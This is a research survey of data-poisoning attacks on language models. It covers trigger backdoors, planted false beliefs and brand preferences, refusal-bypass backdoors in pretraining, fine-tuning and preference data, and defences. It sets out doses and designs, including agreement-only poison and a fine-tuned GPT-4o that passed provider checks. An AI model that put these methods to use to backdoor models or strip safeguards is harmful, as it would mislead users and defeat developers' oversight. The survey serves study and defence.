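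The stage of pretraining made little difference. The team took checkpoints from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of Pythia's 143,000 and trained each on fully poisoned batches with the same learning rate, which sets the size of each update. All three had a high attack success rate after four batches. They also searched for a simple formula that fitted their results:

ASR = 0.0047^(0.37^β)

The formula does not include the size of the dataset. The team describe β as the number of poisoned samples, but the formula matches their results only if β counts fully poisoned batches. It then gives 14% after one batch, 48% after two, 76% after three and 90% after four. They warn that other formulas could fit the same range of data.

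Four batches of 1,024 sequences contain about 4,100 poisoned sequences, compared with 250 documents for gibberish. The comparison is rough because the dense packing wasted some of the poison, but it suggests that the 250 figure is specific to one behaviour and one way of spreading the poison. The better-supported finding is that the number of poisoned samples needed for a given attack barely changes as the amount of clean data grows.

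Once the German trigger worked nearly every time, the team continued pretraining on clean text alone for at least 1,700 steps. The trigger's success rate fell slowly, at a different speed for each of three ways of arranging the earlier poison. One arrangement lost its effect faster than another at first but had the higher success rate after 3,000 steps, so the team draws no conclusion about what makes poison last. In a separate run, they poisoned five batches near the end of Pythia's training schedule and then finished the schedule on clean text. In that run the success rate fell roughly logarithmically, so each doubling of clean training removed about the same amount.

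These tests cover only three thousand steps, about 2% of Pythia's full training run, so they do not show how much of the effect would remain if the poison appeared only early in training. In the gibberish experiments, poisoned documents appeared until the end of training, so the models never went through a long period of clean training that could have weakened the effect.

Clean training also made the backdoor more precise. Just after poisoning, some inputs that only resembled the trigger also made the model switch to German, but this soon became rare with further clean pretraining, making a tester less likely to find the backdoor by accident. The poisoned model's scores on standard benchmarks were within one percentage point of the original's.

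Language switching may be fairly easy to plant because the model can already produce German. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) cites work by Lasnier and others on attention heads, the parts of a model that pass information between tokens. They found that the heads that respond to a language-switching trigger overlap substantially with those that normally encode the output language. This suggests that the poison mostly has to connect a new cue to a skill the model already has.

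Unlike the gibberish models, the Pythia models went through a simulated alignment stage, in which the team trained them to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate to almost zero.

### Why researchers favour gibberish, and what that limits

Souly and colleagues could track the gibberish backdoor throughout pretraining because measuring it requires no fine-tuning. They explain that they couldn't do this for refusal bypass, because a base model (one without post-training) will continue a harmful text with or without the backdoor. They would have had to finish and align every model before measuring it.

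Souly and colleagues class both gibberish and prompt copying as trivial cases, in which the trigger collapses the model's range of possible outputs. Anthropic calls the behaviours low-stakes and says it is unclear whether the same pattern holds for backdoored code or for bypassing safety guardrails, which earlier work found harder to achieve. The AI Security Institute's short public announcement of the result, *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale*, omits that the planted behaviour was gibberish and that the models had no alignment training.

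Hu and colleagues ran the closest test of whether a small number of poisoned documents can plant a more complex behaviour, in this case a trigger that makes an agent run an attacker's command. Their lowest dose was 2,500 documents in a corpus of 100 billion tokens, ten times the 250 documents that were enough for gibberish, though the two doses are close in tokens (about 500,000). After full post-training, Pass@32 was 1.4%, compared with 20% for the same setup with 0.1% poison. A run with twenty times the lowest dose reached only 0.8%, which the team attributed to noise because each lower-dose result comes from a single run.

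This suggests that a few hundred poisoned documents would achieve very little for a behaviour like this one, although the weak effect could come from the post-training as much as from the harder task. It does not refute the claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as the corpus grows, because the team never varied the corpus size.

Fine-tuning results also suggest that the number of poisoned examples isn't the only thing that matters. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that adding clean data of the same kind can strengthen the effect of a fixed amount of poison, and that the same 500 poisoned examples worked at some batch sizes and failed at others.

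For general damage to a model, the share of poisoned data does seem to matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, pretrained models on corpora with larger amounts of poison and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of matched clean models. The relative increase Δ followed a power law in the poison rate ε:

Δ ≈ C × ε^a

The exponent a was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and training time. This surprised the researchers, who prove that under ordinary smoothness conditions Δ should grow with the square of ε, so that diluting the poison tenfold would cut the damage a hundredfold. Whatever the exponent, the same amount of poison does less general harm as the corpus grows. They measured no backdoors, so their law doesn't contradict the finding that a backdoor takes a constant number of poisoned documents. Making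 a model worse for everybody takes a noticeable share of its data, while a gibberish trigger seems to need only a few hundred documents.

It is unclear whether the constant count holds for much larger training runs. K2-Horizon was pretrained on 22 trillion tokens, about 85 times as many as the largest of the 72 gibberish models, and no team appears to have repeated the experiment from scratch at any scale.

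## False beliefs and brand preferences planted in pretraining

Gibberish and prompt-copying backdoors affect only inputs that contain the trigger, but a planted belief can affect anyone who asks about its subject. A developer could find the belief by asking the right question, which is easier than guessing a secret string, but would first have to suspect that someone had targeted that subject.

Planted beliefs also compete with other text in the corpus. Almost nothing there contradicts a gibberish trigger, but an attacker who wants the model to get the height of Mount Everest wrong has to overcome the many documents that give the correct height. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder et al., 2025) cites earlier findings that a model trained on conflicting claims tends to adopt the more frequent one, or the one from the source that looks more trustworthy.

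### Comparing the probabilities of two answers

Researchers who plant beliefs in pretraining usually test for them without letting the model write anything. They take a question, such as which of two printer brands is more reliable, and prepare two answers that favour opposite sides. They then compute how probable the model makes each answer, and count a success if:

P(answer favouring the attacker's side | question) > P(answer favouring the other side | question)

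The score is the share of questions that meet this condition. If the researchers pick the favoured brands at random, an unpoisoned model should score around 50%.

This measure can overstate the effect a chatbot's users would see. A chatbot asked to choose between two brands often replies that it depends on the buyer's needs, so both prepared answers may be very unlikely. A model that gives the attacker's answer a probability of 0.2% and the other 0.1% scores the same as a model that gives them 90% and 1%. The measure can also miss real changes. If poison cuts a model's preference for a true answer from a thousand to one down to two to one, the score doesn't change.

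### Brands and facts through SFT and DPO

Zhang and colleagues planted 50 product preferences and 50 false factual comparisons, such as that Europe is larger than Africa. They chose the favoured products at random. For each product or factual comparison, GPT-4o wrote 50 questions, with an answer for each side. The team used 40 of the questions in the poison and kept 10 for testing. Because the test questions were new wordings of comparisons the model had already seen, the test measures whether a planted belief extends beyond memorised sentences, but not whether it extends to related subjects.

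After SFT and DPO on clean data, the poisoned models favored the attacker's chosen products and false claims more often than unpoisoned models did. The paper shows the size of this shift in a chart but gives no figures in the text. One published answer from the aligned 7-billion-parameter model contains the false claim that California is larger than Texas, with invented areas for both, so the poisoning affected at least some of the text the model generated. The team did not count how often that happened.

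The 100 comparisons appear to have shared the 0.1% poison rate, which leaves about a million tokens for each, or 0.001% of the corpus. The poison contained only 4,000 different conversations, in five chat formats, spread over 100 million tokens, so each conversation probably appeared hundreds of times. An attacker on the web would need more variety, because some developers remove repeated paragraphs.

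### How much of a brand preference survives SFT

Graf and colleagues measured the same kind of belief before and after SFT, so readers can calculate retention. They took three of Zhang and colleagues' product pairs (Citroen over Renault, Boeing over Airbus and Pfizer over Moderna) and wrote 60 questions and answers by hand for each, 40 for training and 20 for testing. They pretrained models with 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text from Dolma 3, at about 40 tokens per parameter. Each model received poison for one pair, in one text format, at a rate of 0.1%, 0.01% or 0.001%. They then ran SFT on clean chat and safety data from the Olmo 3 recipe, without DPO or RL.

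The table gives the shift towards the attacker's brand, in percentage points above a clean model of the same size. The poisoned text here labelled the speakers "User" and "Assistant".

| Parameters | 0.1% poison: before SFT | After SFT | Retention | 0.001% poison: before SFT | After SFT | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 18.6 | 7.4 | 40% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 60% |
| 150 million | 20.1 | 5.6 | 28% | 4.7 | 3.1 | 66% |
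| 260 million | 19.6 | 4.9 | 25% | 6.5 | 4.2 | 65% |
| 709 million | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4% | 11.1 | 1.5 | 14% |
| 1.3 billion | 19.0 | 2.6 | 14% | 11.2 | 2.3 | 21% |

Before SFT, the heavier poison shifted every model by about 20 points. SFT removed most of that shift, and more of it in larger models. Graf and colleagues say that retention fell from about 40% to under 15% as model size increased, but this holds only for the 0.1% rate. At the two lower rates, the largest model kept about a fifth of the effect.

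Increasing the poison a hundredfold made no visible difference after SFT. The largest model scored 2.3, 3.3 and 2.6 points above its clean counterpart at poisoning rates of 0.001%, 0.01% and 0.1%. These gaps are also close to the noise. Each score averages over three brand pairs with 20 test questions each, so a two-point gap could come from one or two questions, and Graf and colleagues give no error bars.

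Before SFT, the number of poisoned tokens predicts the shift much better than the poison rate. The smallest model at 0.01% trained on roughly 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. The 709-million-parameter model at 0.001% trained on about 284,000, in a corpus eleven times as large, and shifted by 11.1. From about 2.5 million poisoned tokens upwards, the shift levels off at 18 to 21 points whatever the model's size. This resembles Souly and colleagues' finding that planting a gibberish trigger takes a roughly constant number of poisoned documents. The pattern might not hold for a well-documented fact, because a larger corpus would contain more text that contradicts the poison, whereas direct comparisons of Citroen with Renault are presumably rare on the web.

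The text format mattered only after SFT. Graf and colleagues also wrote the poison with "Q" and "A" labels and as plain text without labels. At the 0.1% rate, every format shifted the untuned models by 17 to 21 points. After SFT, the 1.3-billion-parameter model kept a shift of 2.6 points from the User/Assistant format and 2.2 from the Q/A format, but the unlabelled text left it 0.3 points below the clean model. In the two smallest models, the unlabelled text had worked best.

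The weak result for unlabelled text in larger models is a problem for an attacker who poisons web pages. Most of the team's belief claims survived paraphrasing, but the question-and-answer format survived in only a third of the pages. Paraphrased poison would therefore often resemble unlabelled text, the format with the least lasting effect.

### Why the two experiments seem to disagree

Zhang and colleagues reported that planted beliefs persist through alignment in models of up to 7 billion parameters. If the trend in Graf and colleagues' results continued to that size, almost none of the effect would remain. The two results disagree less than they appear to, because even a shift of 2.6 points would count as persistence if it is real. Zhang and colleagues also did not score beliefs before SFT, so their models could have lost most of the effect too.

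The training differed in several ways that could account for the rest:

- Zhang and colleagues used older public datasets for SFT, while Graf and colleagues used chat and safety data from a much more recent recipe and went through it twice. The newer data may simply overwrite more. Zhang and colleagues added DPO, though, which gave their poison a second stage to survive.
- Zhang and colleagues' poison imitated five chat formats and Graf and colleagues' used one format per model. A model that has seen a preference in five formats may be more likely to carry it over to a sixth, which is what the test after SFT requires.
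- Zhang and colleagues' largest model was undertrained, while Graf and colleagues gave each model twice the commonly recommended amount of text.
- Half of Zhang and colleagues' comparisons were factual, and Graf and colleagues tested only brands.

The amount of poison is unlikely to explain the difference. Zhang and colleagues used about a million tokens per belief, and Graf and colleagues' largest model was trained on between about 500,000 and 52 million poisoned tokens. The most useful next experiment would put the same poisoned models through both alignment recipes. Until then, Graf and colleagues' figures are the better guide to the size of the effect because they include results from before and after SFT, but they cover only one recipe and models far smaller than commercial ones.

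### Synthetic document fine-tuning

Much more is known about planting beliefs in finished models, because safety researchers do it on purpose. For example, they might want a model to hold false information about making a weapon, so that anyone who gets past its refusals learns nothing useful. *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning* (Wang, Griffin and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method, synthetic document finetuning (SDF). A language model writes thousands of varied documents, such as news reports and textbook passages, in which the false claim is true. These documents are declaration poison. The researchers then train a chat model to predict the next token of the documents, as in pretraining.

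Wang and colleagues count a model as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with the claim across many contexts, and leave open whether language models have beliefs in any fuller sense. They planted 12 false claims, each with 40,000 documents, mainly in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Some claims concerned recent events, while others, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge. In the easier tests, they asked the model multiple-choice or open questions. In the hardest, they gave it full descriptions of the true and false versions and asked which was more likely.

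The planted claims passed most tests, but scores on the hardest test fell as the claims became less plausible. Haiku used the false inverse cube law to solve a physics problem, but then identified the correct law when shown descriptions of both. The team also trained the model on false information about four dangerous topics. When they overcame its refusals with a prompt containing 400 examples of compliance, it nearly always gave the false version.

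### How deeply the planted facts are held

Slocum and colleagues tested whether such beliefs behave like a model's ordinary knowledge or more like a line it has learned to repeat. They planted 24 false facts, one at a time, in Meta's chat model Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. They compared SDF with putting an instruction in the prompt and with directly editing the weights that store a fact. Each SDF run mixed 40,000 synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each with the same number of ordinary web pages.

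The first test was whether a model used the false fact when no one mentioned it. For example, a model trained to believe that cakes bake at 450°F had to write code for a smart oven or estimate a bakery's spending on equipment maintenance. SDF and prompting both produced answers consistent with the false facts on such tasks, except with some of the most implausible facts. Editing the weights mostly failed to do so.

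SDF models mostly kept the false belief when challenged, while prompted models often dropped it. In one test, a second model argued against the belief over four turns of conversation. In another, the researchers told the model that its recent training had included something false and asked it to reason from first principles. Letting a reasoning model think for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken SDF beliefs either. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) likewise reports that 25 models, each fine-tuned on 10,000 documents about one fact, resisted push-back better than models given their facts in the prompt.

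Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, to tell true statements from false ones. Ordinary probes classified most SDF facts as true. A stricter probe, trained on planted facts as well and tested on facts it had not seen, identified most of the planted falsehoods. It missed every false event dated after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its pretraining data ends) and three of the five dated shortly before the cutoff.

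Plausibility was the best predictor of how well a false fact took hold. The probability that the original model assigned to the false answer explained nearly 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. Attributing claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no difference, so unknown sources did not seem to weaken the effect. Paraphrases of one description were enough to make the model repeat the false fact when asked directly, but much more diverse documents were needed before it influenced the model's reasoning about related subjects.

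Planting a false belief takes few documents. Belief usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or about one to five million tokens, though the least plausible facts needed more. Across models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, belief was at least as strong in larger models as in smaller ones.

A planted fact can also affect unrelated answers and beliefs. Plain SDF made models bring up the subject in unrelated answers, though mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this. The online post *What happens when you train models on false facts* describes uneven spread in two small models. Training changed related beliefs in the expected direction in the 3-billion-parameter model, but it also changed unrelated ones. The 8-billion-parameter model kept its unrelated beliefs but did not always update the related ones. Another post, *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*,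 argues that measurement is the main problem because a model has a collection of belief-like tendencies and no single belief to check, which fits the gravity example.

### What carries over to pretraining

SDF imitates pretraining in how it trains the model and in how its text looks. Wang and colleagues found that their synthetic documents worked about as well as real web documents, and sometimes better, at teaching a model about real events after its training cutoff. The amounts of text are also similar. SDF needs one to five million tokens, and the brand preferences in Graf and colleagues' untuned models levelled off at around 2.5 million. Five million tokens would be less than 0.0001% of Olmo 3's pretraining run.

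But SDF reverses the order of the stages. The researchers plant documents in a model that has already had its post-training, as a customer fine-tuning a finished model would, and do no further training afterward. Their results therefore show how firmly a model can hold a false fact, but very little about whether the fact would survive SFT, DPO and RL. This also explains how SDF can work as well or better on larger models, while Graf and colleagues saw larger models lose more. That loss happened during SFT, and with SDF, no SFT follows the planted documents.

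SDF documents are also much more concentrated than web poison. Half of the SDF training data concerned a single claim, while a poisoned pretraining corpus would contain trillions of tokens on other subjects and some that directly contradict the claim. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) tested an intermediate case by training models, after pretraining but before alignment training, on synthetic documents about the principles a model should follow. Two models with identical alignment training could end up with different values depending on which documents they had trained on. So text from before alignment training can still affect a model's values afterward, although the alignment training in that experiment did not conflict with the documents.

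The plausibility results should carry over better because they depend on what the model has learned from the rest of its training data. An attacker would find it easiest to plant a brand preference or a claim about an obscure recent event, and hardest to plant an error about Mount Everest. Zhang and colleagues reported a shift on such errors, but they scored it by forced choice, which resembles the easier SDF tests. A model that picks the wrong mountain on such a test might still correct itself when it sees both answers.

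### Medical misinformation

Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested a more harmful kind of false belief in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, published in *Nature Medicine*. They replaced 0.001% of a 4-billion-parameter model's training tokens (one million out of 100 billion) with vaccine misinformation, in about 2,000 articles written by a language model. Harmful medical content in the model's output rose by 4.8%. Poisoned models did as well as clean ones on the standard medical benchmarks, so a developer who relied on those would not have noticed the attack.

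The increase is small, but clinicians judged text the models wrote, which is closer to what a patient would read than a comparison of two probabilities. The poison budget is also about the same as the one Zhang and colleagues used for each belief. The team proposed checking a model's output against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of established relations between diseases, drugs and other medical concepts. This check caught 91.9% of the harmful passages. It works regardless of what caused the error, but only in fields that have such a database.

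### Seeding the web in practice

The best-known suspected attempt to plant beliefs at scale is the Pravda network, about 150 websites that republish pro-Kremlin material in dozens of languages. In early 2025 the American Sunlight Project, a US group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles a year. Because the sites are awkward to use and attract few human readers, the group suspected that they were meant mainly for web crawlers and the models trained on what the crawlers collect, a practice it called LLM grooming.

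In a March 2025 audit, NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, put false claims from the Pravda network to ten leading chatbots, which repeated them in about a third of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed the usual reading of this result in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* later that year. In their own test of four chatbots, about 5% of answers repeated disinformation and 8% referred to Pravda sites. They argue that the references come mostly from data voids, which are narrow subjects with so few reliable sources that a search finds little except the propaganda. On this view, the network has not manipulated the models, and the remedy is better coverage of those subjects.

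Neither audit can show an effect through training, because both tested finished chatbots that can search the web. A chatbot that cites a Pravda page most likely retrieved it through search. This influence starts as soon as a search engine indexes the page and stops when the page disappears or the chatbot's developer blocks the site. Influence through training would appear only in models trained after the crawl, and it would persist with search turned off and after every page was gone. Testing the same model with and without search, on claims that only the network made, would distinguish influence through training from influence through search.

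The pretraining experiments suggest that the network could influence models through training, but they give no strong reason to expect a large effect. If all 3.6 million articles had entered Olmo 3's web corpus, they would have made up about 0.04% of the roughly 9.7 billion documents left after deduplication. That is above the lowest poisoning rates that shifted Graf and colleagues' untuned models, but their poison concerned a single brand pair, while the network's articles cover a large number of stories. Many of the articles are also translations or near-copies, so language filters and deduplication would remove much of this material before training, and SFT could then weaken the effect of the rest. The claims most likely to get through are about obscure recent events, because little other text contradicts them. Web searches about such events are also the most likely to return the network's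 own pages.

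## Refusal bypass in pretraining and in fine-tuning

Refusal bypass has to overcome training that developers carry out specifically to prevent it, whereas a planted belief competes with whatever else the corpus contains on its subject. A refusal-bypass attack makes a model stop refusing harmful requests either altogether or only when a trigger is present. Researchers call the triggered form a jailbreak backdoor.

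A developer can detect the untriggered form much more easily. Ordinary safety tests measure how often a model complies with harmful requests, so they catch a model that has lost its refusals altogether. They miss a jailbreak backdoor because the test requests don't contain the trigger. Planting a backdoor can still weaken refusals in general, however. *The 'Sure' Trap* (Tan, Huang and Li, 2025) notes that fine-tuning on openly harmful answers often makes a model comply without any trigger, which exposes the attack. Experiments with triggers therefore usually also train the model to refuse harmful requests that lack the trigger, so that it complies only when the trigger is present.

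### Pretraining poison disturbed the output but left refusals in place

Zhang and colleagues ran the main direct test of refusal bypass through pretraining poisoning. They poisoned the data with chats in which a harmful request and the trigger led to an unsafe answer. After SFT and DPO, they gave the poisoned and clean models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a standard test set, with the trigger added, and labelled the answers with Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier. They found no consistent evidence that the poisoned models were less safe than the clean ones.

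The trigger still had an effect. Poisoned models often answered with incoherent text, while clean models answered the same prompts normally. In one published example, the clean model gives a safe reply and the poisoned one rambles, with hints of unsafe content. So the poison survived alignment training in some form, but the attacker would not have gotten usable help.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations. One is that safety training overwrote the link between the trigger and compliance. Their set-up made this more likely because they took both the harmful requests in the poison and the safety examples for SFT from the same public dataset, HH-RLHF. The models therefore learned to refuse the kind of request that the poison had taught them to answer.

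The other explanation is that the models were too weak to learn the behaviour. A coherent answer to a harmful request is harder to produce than gibberish or a copy of the prompt. The undertrained 7-billion-parameter model averaged 51% on eight general benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained original. In a sample taken before any alignment training, this model responded to the trigger and a harmful request with rambling text and no usable answer, while the prompt-copying model of the same size could already repeat a prompt exactly. This suggests the models were too weak, but it is only one sample.

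The saved checkpoints could help separate the two explanations. The team planned to release 105 of them, covering every model after pretraining, after SFT and after DPO. Researchers could give the pretrained checkpoints harmful requests with the trigger, in the chat formats that the poison used, and score the answers for coherence. Counting harmful answers would not be enough, since even a clean model gives them before alignment training. If coherent answers disappeared during SFT, that would point to overwriting. If the answers were incoherent from the start, that would point to weakness, and the next step would be to repeat the attack on a fully pretrained model.

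Two other results are indirectly relevant. Souly and colleagues nearly eliminated a language-switching trigger in a pretrained model by training the model on the opposite behaviour. The model had learned the trigger very well, so a weakly learned trigger can't explain the loss, but switching languages is a different behaviour from answering harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work by Hubinger and colleagues, whose backdoors survived safety training. Hubinger's team planted those backdoors by fine-tuning on large amounts of malicious data, which an attacker on the open web could not do.

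The negative result therefore covers one dose (0.1%), one alignment recipe and models well short of commercial quality. That dose was ample for gibberish but not enough for refusal bypass here, though this doesn't rule out planting it in pretraining.

### How many poisoned examples fine-tuning takes

Fine-tuning usually starts from a model that can already write a good answer to almost any request, so the poison has only to change when it does so. Souly and colleagues tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta, using three kinds of example:

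- harmless instructions with normal answers;
- harmful requests without the trigger, followed by refusals;
- harmful requests with the trigger, followed by harmful answers.

Only the last kind of example is poisoned. The team always used equal numbers of refusals and poisoned examples, and varied the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. They kept only harmful requests that the original model refused. They also removed training requests that resembled the test requests, so the score reflects requests the model had not seen. GPT-4o judged whether each answer complied.

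The number of poisoned examples largely determined the attack success rate, and the amount of clean data made little difference. The team fitted a formula to the results, in which n is the size of the fine-tuning set and β the number of poisoned examples:

ASR = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

It gives these success rates:

| Poisoned examples | 1,000 in total | 10,000 in total | 100,000 in total |
|---|---|---|---|
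| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Thirty poisoned examples make up 3% of the smallest set and 0.03% of the largest, yet the predicted success rate is only four percentage points lower for the largest. The number of poisoned examples needed for a fixed success rate grows very slowly, roughly with the logarithm of the logarithm of n. Like the team's formula for the German trigger, this one only summarizes the data. Its predictions also can't exceed 86%, although one model that the team studied in detail complied with 96% of triggered requests.

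That model was fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, 100 of them poisoned. It refused every harmful request without the trigger and 93% of those with a string resembling the trigger. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound harmful, it refused 39%, up from 6% before fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned without poison refused 29%, so the rest of the data caused much of the increase. A tester who did not know the trigger would probably have thought the model was too cautious.

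The poisoned model's general ability declined, with accuracy on an easy science test falling from 95% to 75%. The model fine-tuned without poison fell further, to 50%, which suggests that the clean examples caused the drop. The drop would therefore have given a developer no reason to suspect a backdoor.

Souly and colleagues repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share of the dataset, but the model needed more of them. The team couldn't explain why because OpenAI does not publish how its service trains models, but the learning rate is one possible reason. When the team planted a language-switching trigger in the same model, the attack's success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples. Raising the learning rate sixteenfold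 cut the number needed from 90 to 20. The number needed therefore stays constant across dataset sizes only for a given training set-up.

### Poison whose answers contain nothing harmful

A moderation filter could catch harmful answers in a fine-tuning set, so Tan and colleagues left them out. They added a one-word trigger to harmful requests that the model refused and paired each request with a single word of agreement. As in Souly and colleagues' design, they also included an equal number of harmful requests with refusals, and the rest of the data was harmless.

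The experiments used Llama models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, fine-tuned on 1,000 to 10,000 examples. Above about 50 poisoned examples, the models began nearly every answer to a triggered request with the word of agreement, and 60% to 80% of these answers went on to give harmful content. Without the trigger, fewer than 15% of the smaller model's answers were harmful. Neither the size of the dataset nor the choice of trigger word made much difference.

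GPT-3.5-turbo learned to say the word just as reliably but then stopped, so almost none of its answers were harmful. Tan and colleagues attribute this to stronger alignment training, which they think taught the model to separate agreeing from providing content. A simpler explanation is that GPT-3.5-turbo did exactly what the training examples showed and the Llama models did not. Evidence from one commercial model whose training is secret can't show which explanation is right.

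The attack is also easier to detect than its innocuous answers suggest, because the harmful requests are still in the data and a developer could search for many different requests with the same one-word answer. Tan and colleagues also tried a version in which both the requests and the answers were harmless. It needed about 150 poisoned examples before the model reliably gave the word of agreement, and it was much weaker. The smaller Llama model gave harmful answers to about 20% of triggered requests, compared with 5% without the trigger, and GPT-3.5-turbo's rate stayed near zero.

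### Poison in the developer's own data

Souly et al. and Tan et al. describe an attacker, perhaps a contractor, who adds poisoned examples to a developer's instruction data. However, both teams fine-tuned chat models that had already been through alignment training, and they measured attack success immediately afterward. Their results therefore apply better to a customer's fine-tuning job than to a developer's pipeline, where DPO or RL would usually follow.

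In another experiment, Souly and colleagues put all the harmful examples, both poisoned and refused, at the start of fine-tuning and followed them with only harmless data, which contained neither the trigger nor any refusals. After about 100,000 harmless examples, the attack's success rate was close to zero, however much poison the model had seen. Clean data can therefore erase the backdoor when it comes after the poison, although it makes little difference when mixed in. A developer's later training stages would also contain refusals, which should weaken the backdoor more. Neither team tested DPO or RL after the poison.

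An attacker can also poison preference data. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) studies a dishonest annotator in the then-standard form of RL, where annotators write prompts and choose the better of two answers, and a reward model learns from their choices. The dishonest annotator adds a trigger to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as the better one.

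Rando and Tramèr simulated this with Llama 2 models and a public set of human preferences. They measured the reward model's accuracy, meaning how often it scored the safer answer higher. An accuracy below 50% with the trigger means the reward model scored the more harmful answer higher in most cases. The table covers the 7-billion-parameter models, with one pass of RL.

| Poisoned share of preference data | Reward model accuracy, no trigger | Reward model accuracy, with trigger | Backdoor in the final model? |
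|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 73.1% | 73.3% | No |
| 1% | 74.6% | 42.3% | No |
| 3% | 74.1% | 38.2% | No |
| 4% | 74.0% | 30.4% | No |
| 5% | 74.4% | 28.2% | Yes |
| 10% | 74.1% | 27.2% | Yes, stronger |

Poisoning just 0.5% of the data, or 212 examples, cut the reward model's accuracy to 42.5% when the trigger was present. But the backdoor appeared in the language model only at 5%, which is over 2,000 examples. Rando and Tramèr explain that during RL the attacker controls the prompts but not the answers. The language model has to write a harmful answer itself before the reward model can reinforce it, and it rarely does so after SFT on mostly safe data. Answers to prompts without the trigger stayed as safe as before.

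Rando and Tramèr conclude that in RL the poisoning rate matters more than the number of poisoned prompts. At a 3% rate, the backdoor appeared after two passes of RL over the data, but it was weaker than at 5% with one pass, even though the model had trained on more poisoned prompts in total. Their conclusion is contrary to the pattern in SFT, though training on the same prompts twice is not equivalent to training on twice as many prompts.

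They also found that SFT alone on the poisoned data did not produce a backdoor that worked on new requests, and concluded that RL made the backdoor general. Later SFT experiments do not support that as a general rule, since Souly and colleagues' backdoor worked on unseen requests after SFT alone. But their poison contained fully harmful answers, which an attacker who can only choose between two existing answers might not have.

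Rando and Tramèr assumed that the same prompts serve both the reward model and RL, and that nobody checks the annotators' choices. They considered a 5% poisoning rate probably impractical for a real attacker. Many preference-training recipes now use DPO, which needs no reward model. An attacker's chosen answers would then train the language model directly, without the step where Rando and Tramèr's attack lost most of its effect, so a smaller share of poison might be enough. PoisonBench, a 2024 benchmark by Fu and others, covers attacks on preference training, including DPO, and Souly and colleagues cite it as evidence that such attacks are feasible.

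### Poison in a customer's fine-tuning job

A customer who wants a model without refusals doesn't need a trigger, because the provider is the only tester to deceive. In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) measured how easily this kind of fine-tuning removes refusals in models of different sizes. They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 5,000 examples each. Most examples were passages from books, and 0% to 2% (at most 100 examples) were harmful requests with compliant answers, which each model saw five times. A judge model scored answers to 50 harmful requests from 0 to 1 for willingness and usefulness. The researchers measured how much this score rose during fine-tuning.

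Larger models learned more harmful behaviour from the same data. In a regression that controlled for model family and poison rate, the score rose by 0.063 for each unit of the logarithm of model size (p = 0.001). If the logarithm was natural, a model ten times larger would score about 0.15 higher. Larger models may learn more from each example, or fine-tuning may remove their safety training more easily, but the experiment doesn't show which. Bowen and colleagues suggest testing whether larger models also learn harmless behaviour faster, which would favour the first explanation.

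The trend has exceptions. In the Gemma 2 family, larger models were less vulnerable, and the team estimated a 96% probability that this reversal was real. However, they note that the smallest Gemma 2 model was unusually easy to corrupt, which could produce the same pattern. Rando and Tramèr saw no difference in vulnerability between models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, but that is a narrow range. From experiments in their survey, Li and colleagues report that the success of fine-tuning attacks depends heavily on the model and does not rise steadily with size.

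A customer can also weaken a model's refusals by accident. Li and colleagues confirm that fine-tuning on entirely benign examples can compromise the safety of chat models. Rejecting harmful uploads is therefore not enough to protect a model, and the provider also has to test the fine-tuned model.

OpenAI did both when Bowen and colleagues ran their experiments in 2024. Its checks found harmful behaviour in the fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and OpenAI disabled those models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 had no such check after training, and both learned a moderate amount of harmful behaviour. The team later used altered examples to get a poisoned GPT-4o past the checks, and that model refused only 4% of harmful test requests.

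### Fine-tuning that protects refusals

Instead of testing the finished model and rejecting it, a provider could change the training so that refusals survive. Many methods add a penalty when the model becomes less likely to give safe responses. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, argue that such penalties control only the average. They measure the damage to each example in a set of safe responses as

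Δ = ln P(safe response | original model) − ln P(safe response | fine-tuned model)

If 5% of the examples have a Δ of 2 and the rest have a Δ of zero, the average is only 0.1, but the safe response has become about seven times less likely on that 5%. Entesari and Fazlyab instead limit the share of examples whose Δ exceeds a threshold. In their main experiments, no more than 5% may exceed 0.1.

At each training step, the method computes the usual update and checks whether it would break the limit. If it would, the method makes the smallest correction that keeps the model within the limit. Because a share of examples changes in jumps, which gradient-based training can't handle, the method replaces it with a continuous function that is never smaller than the true share. The guarantee is exact only if the method checks all the safety data at every step. In practice it checks small samples, so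 the model can exceed the limit.

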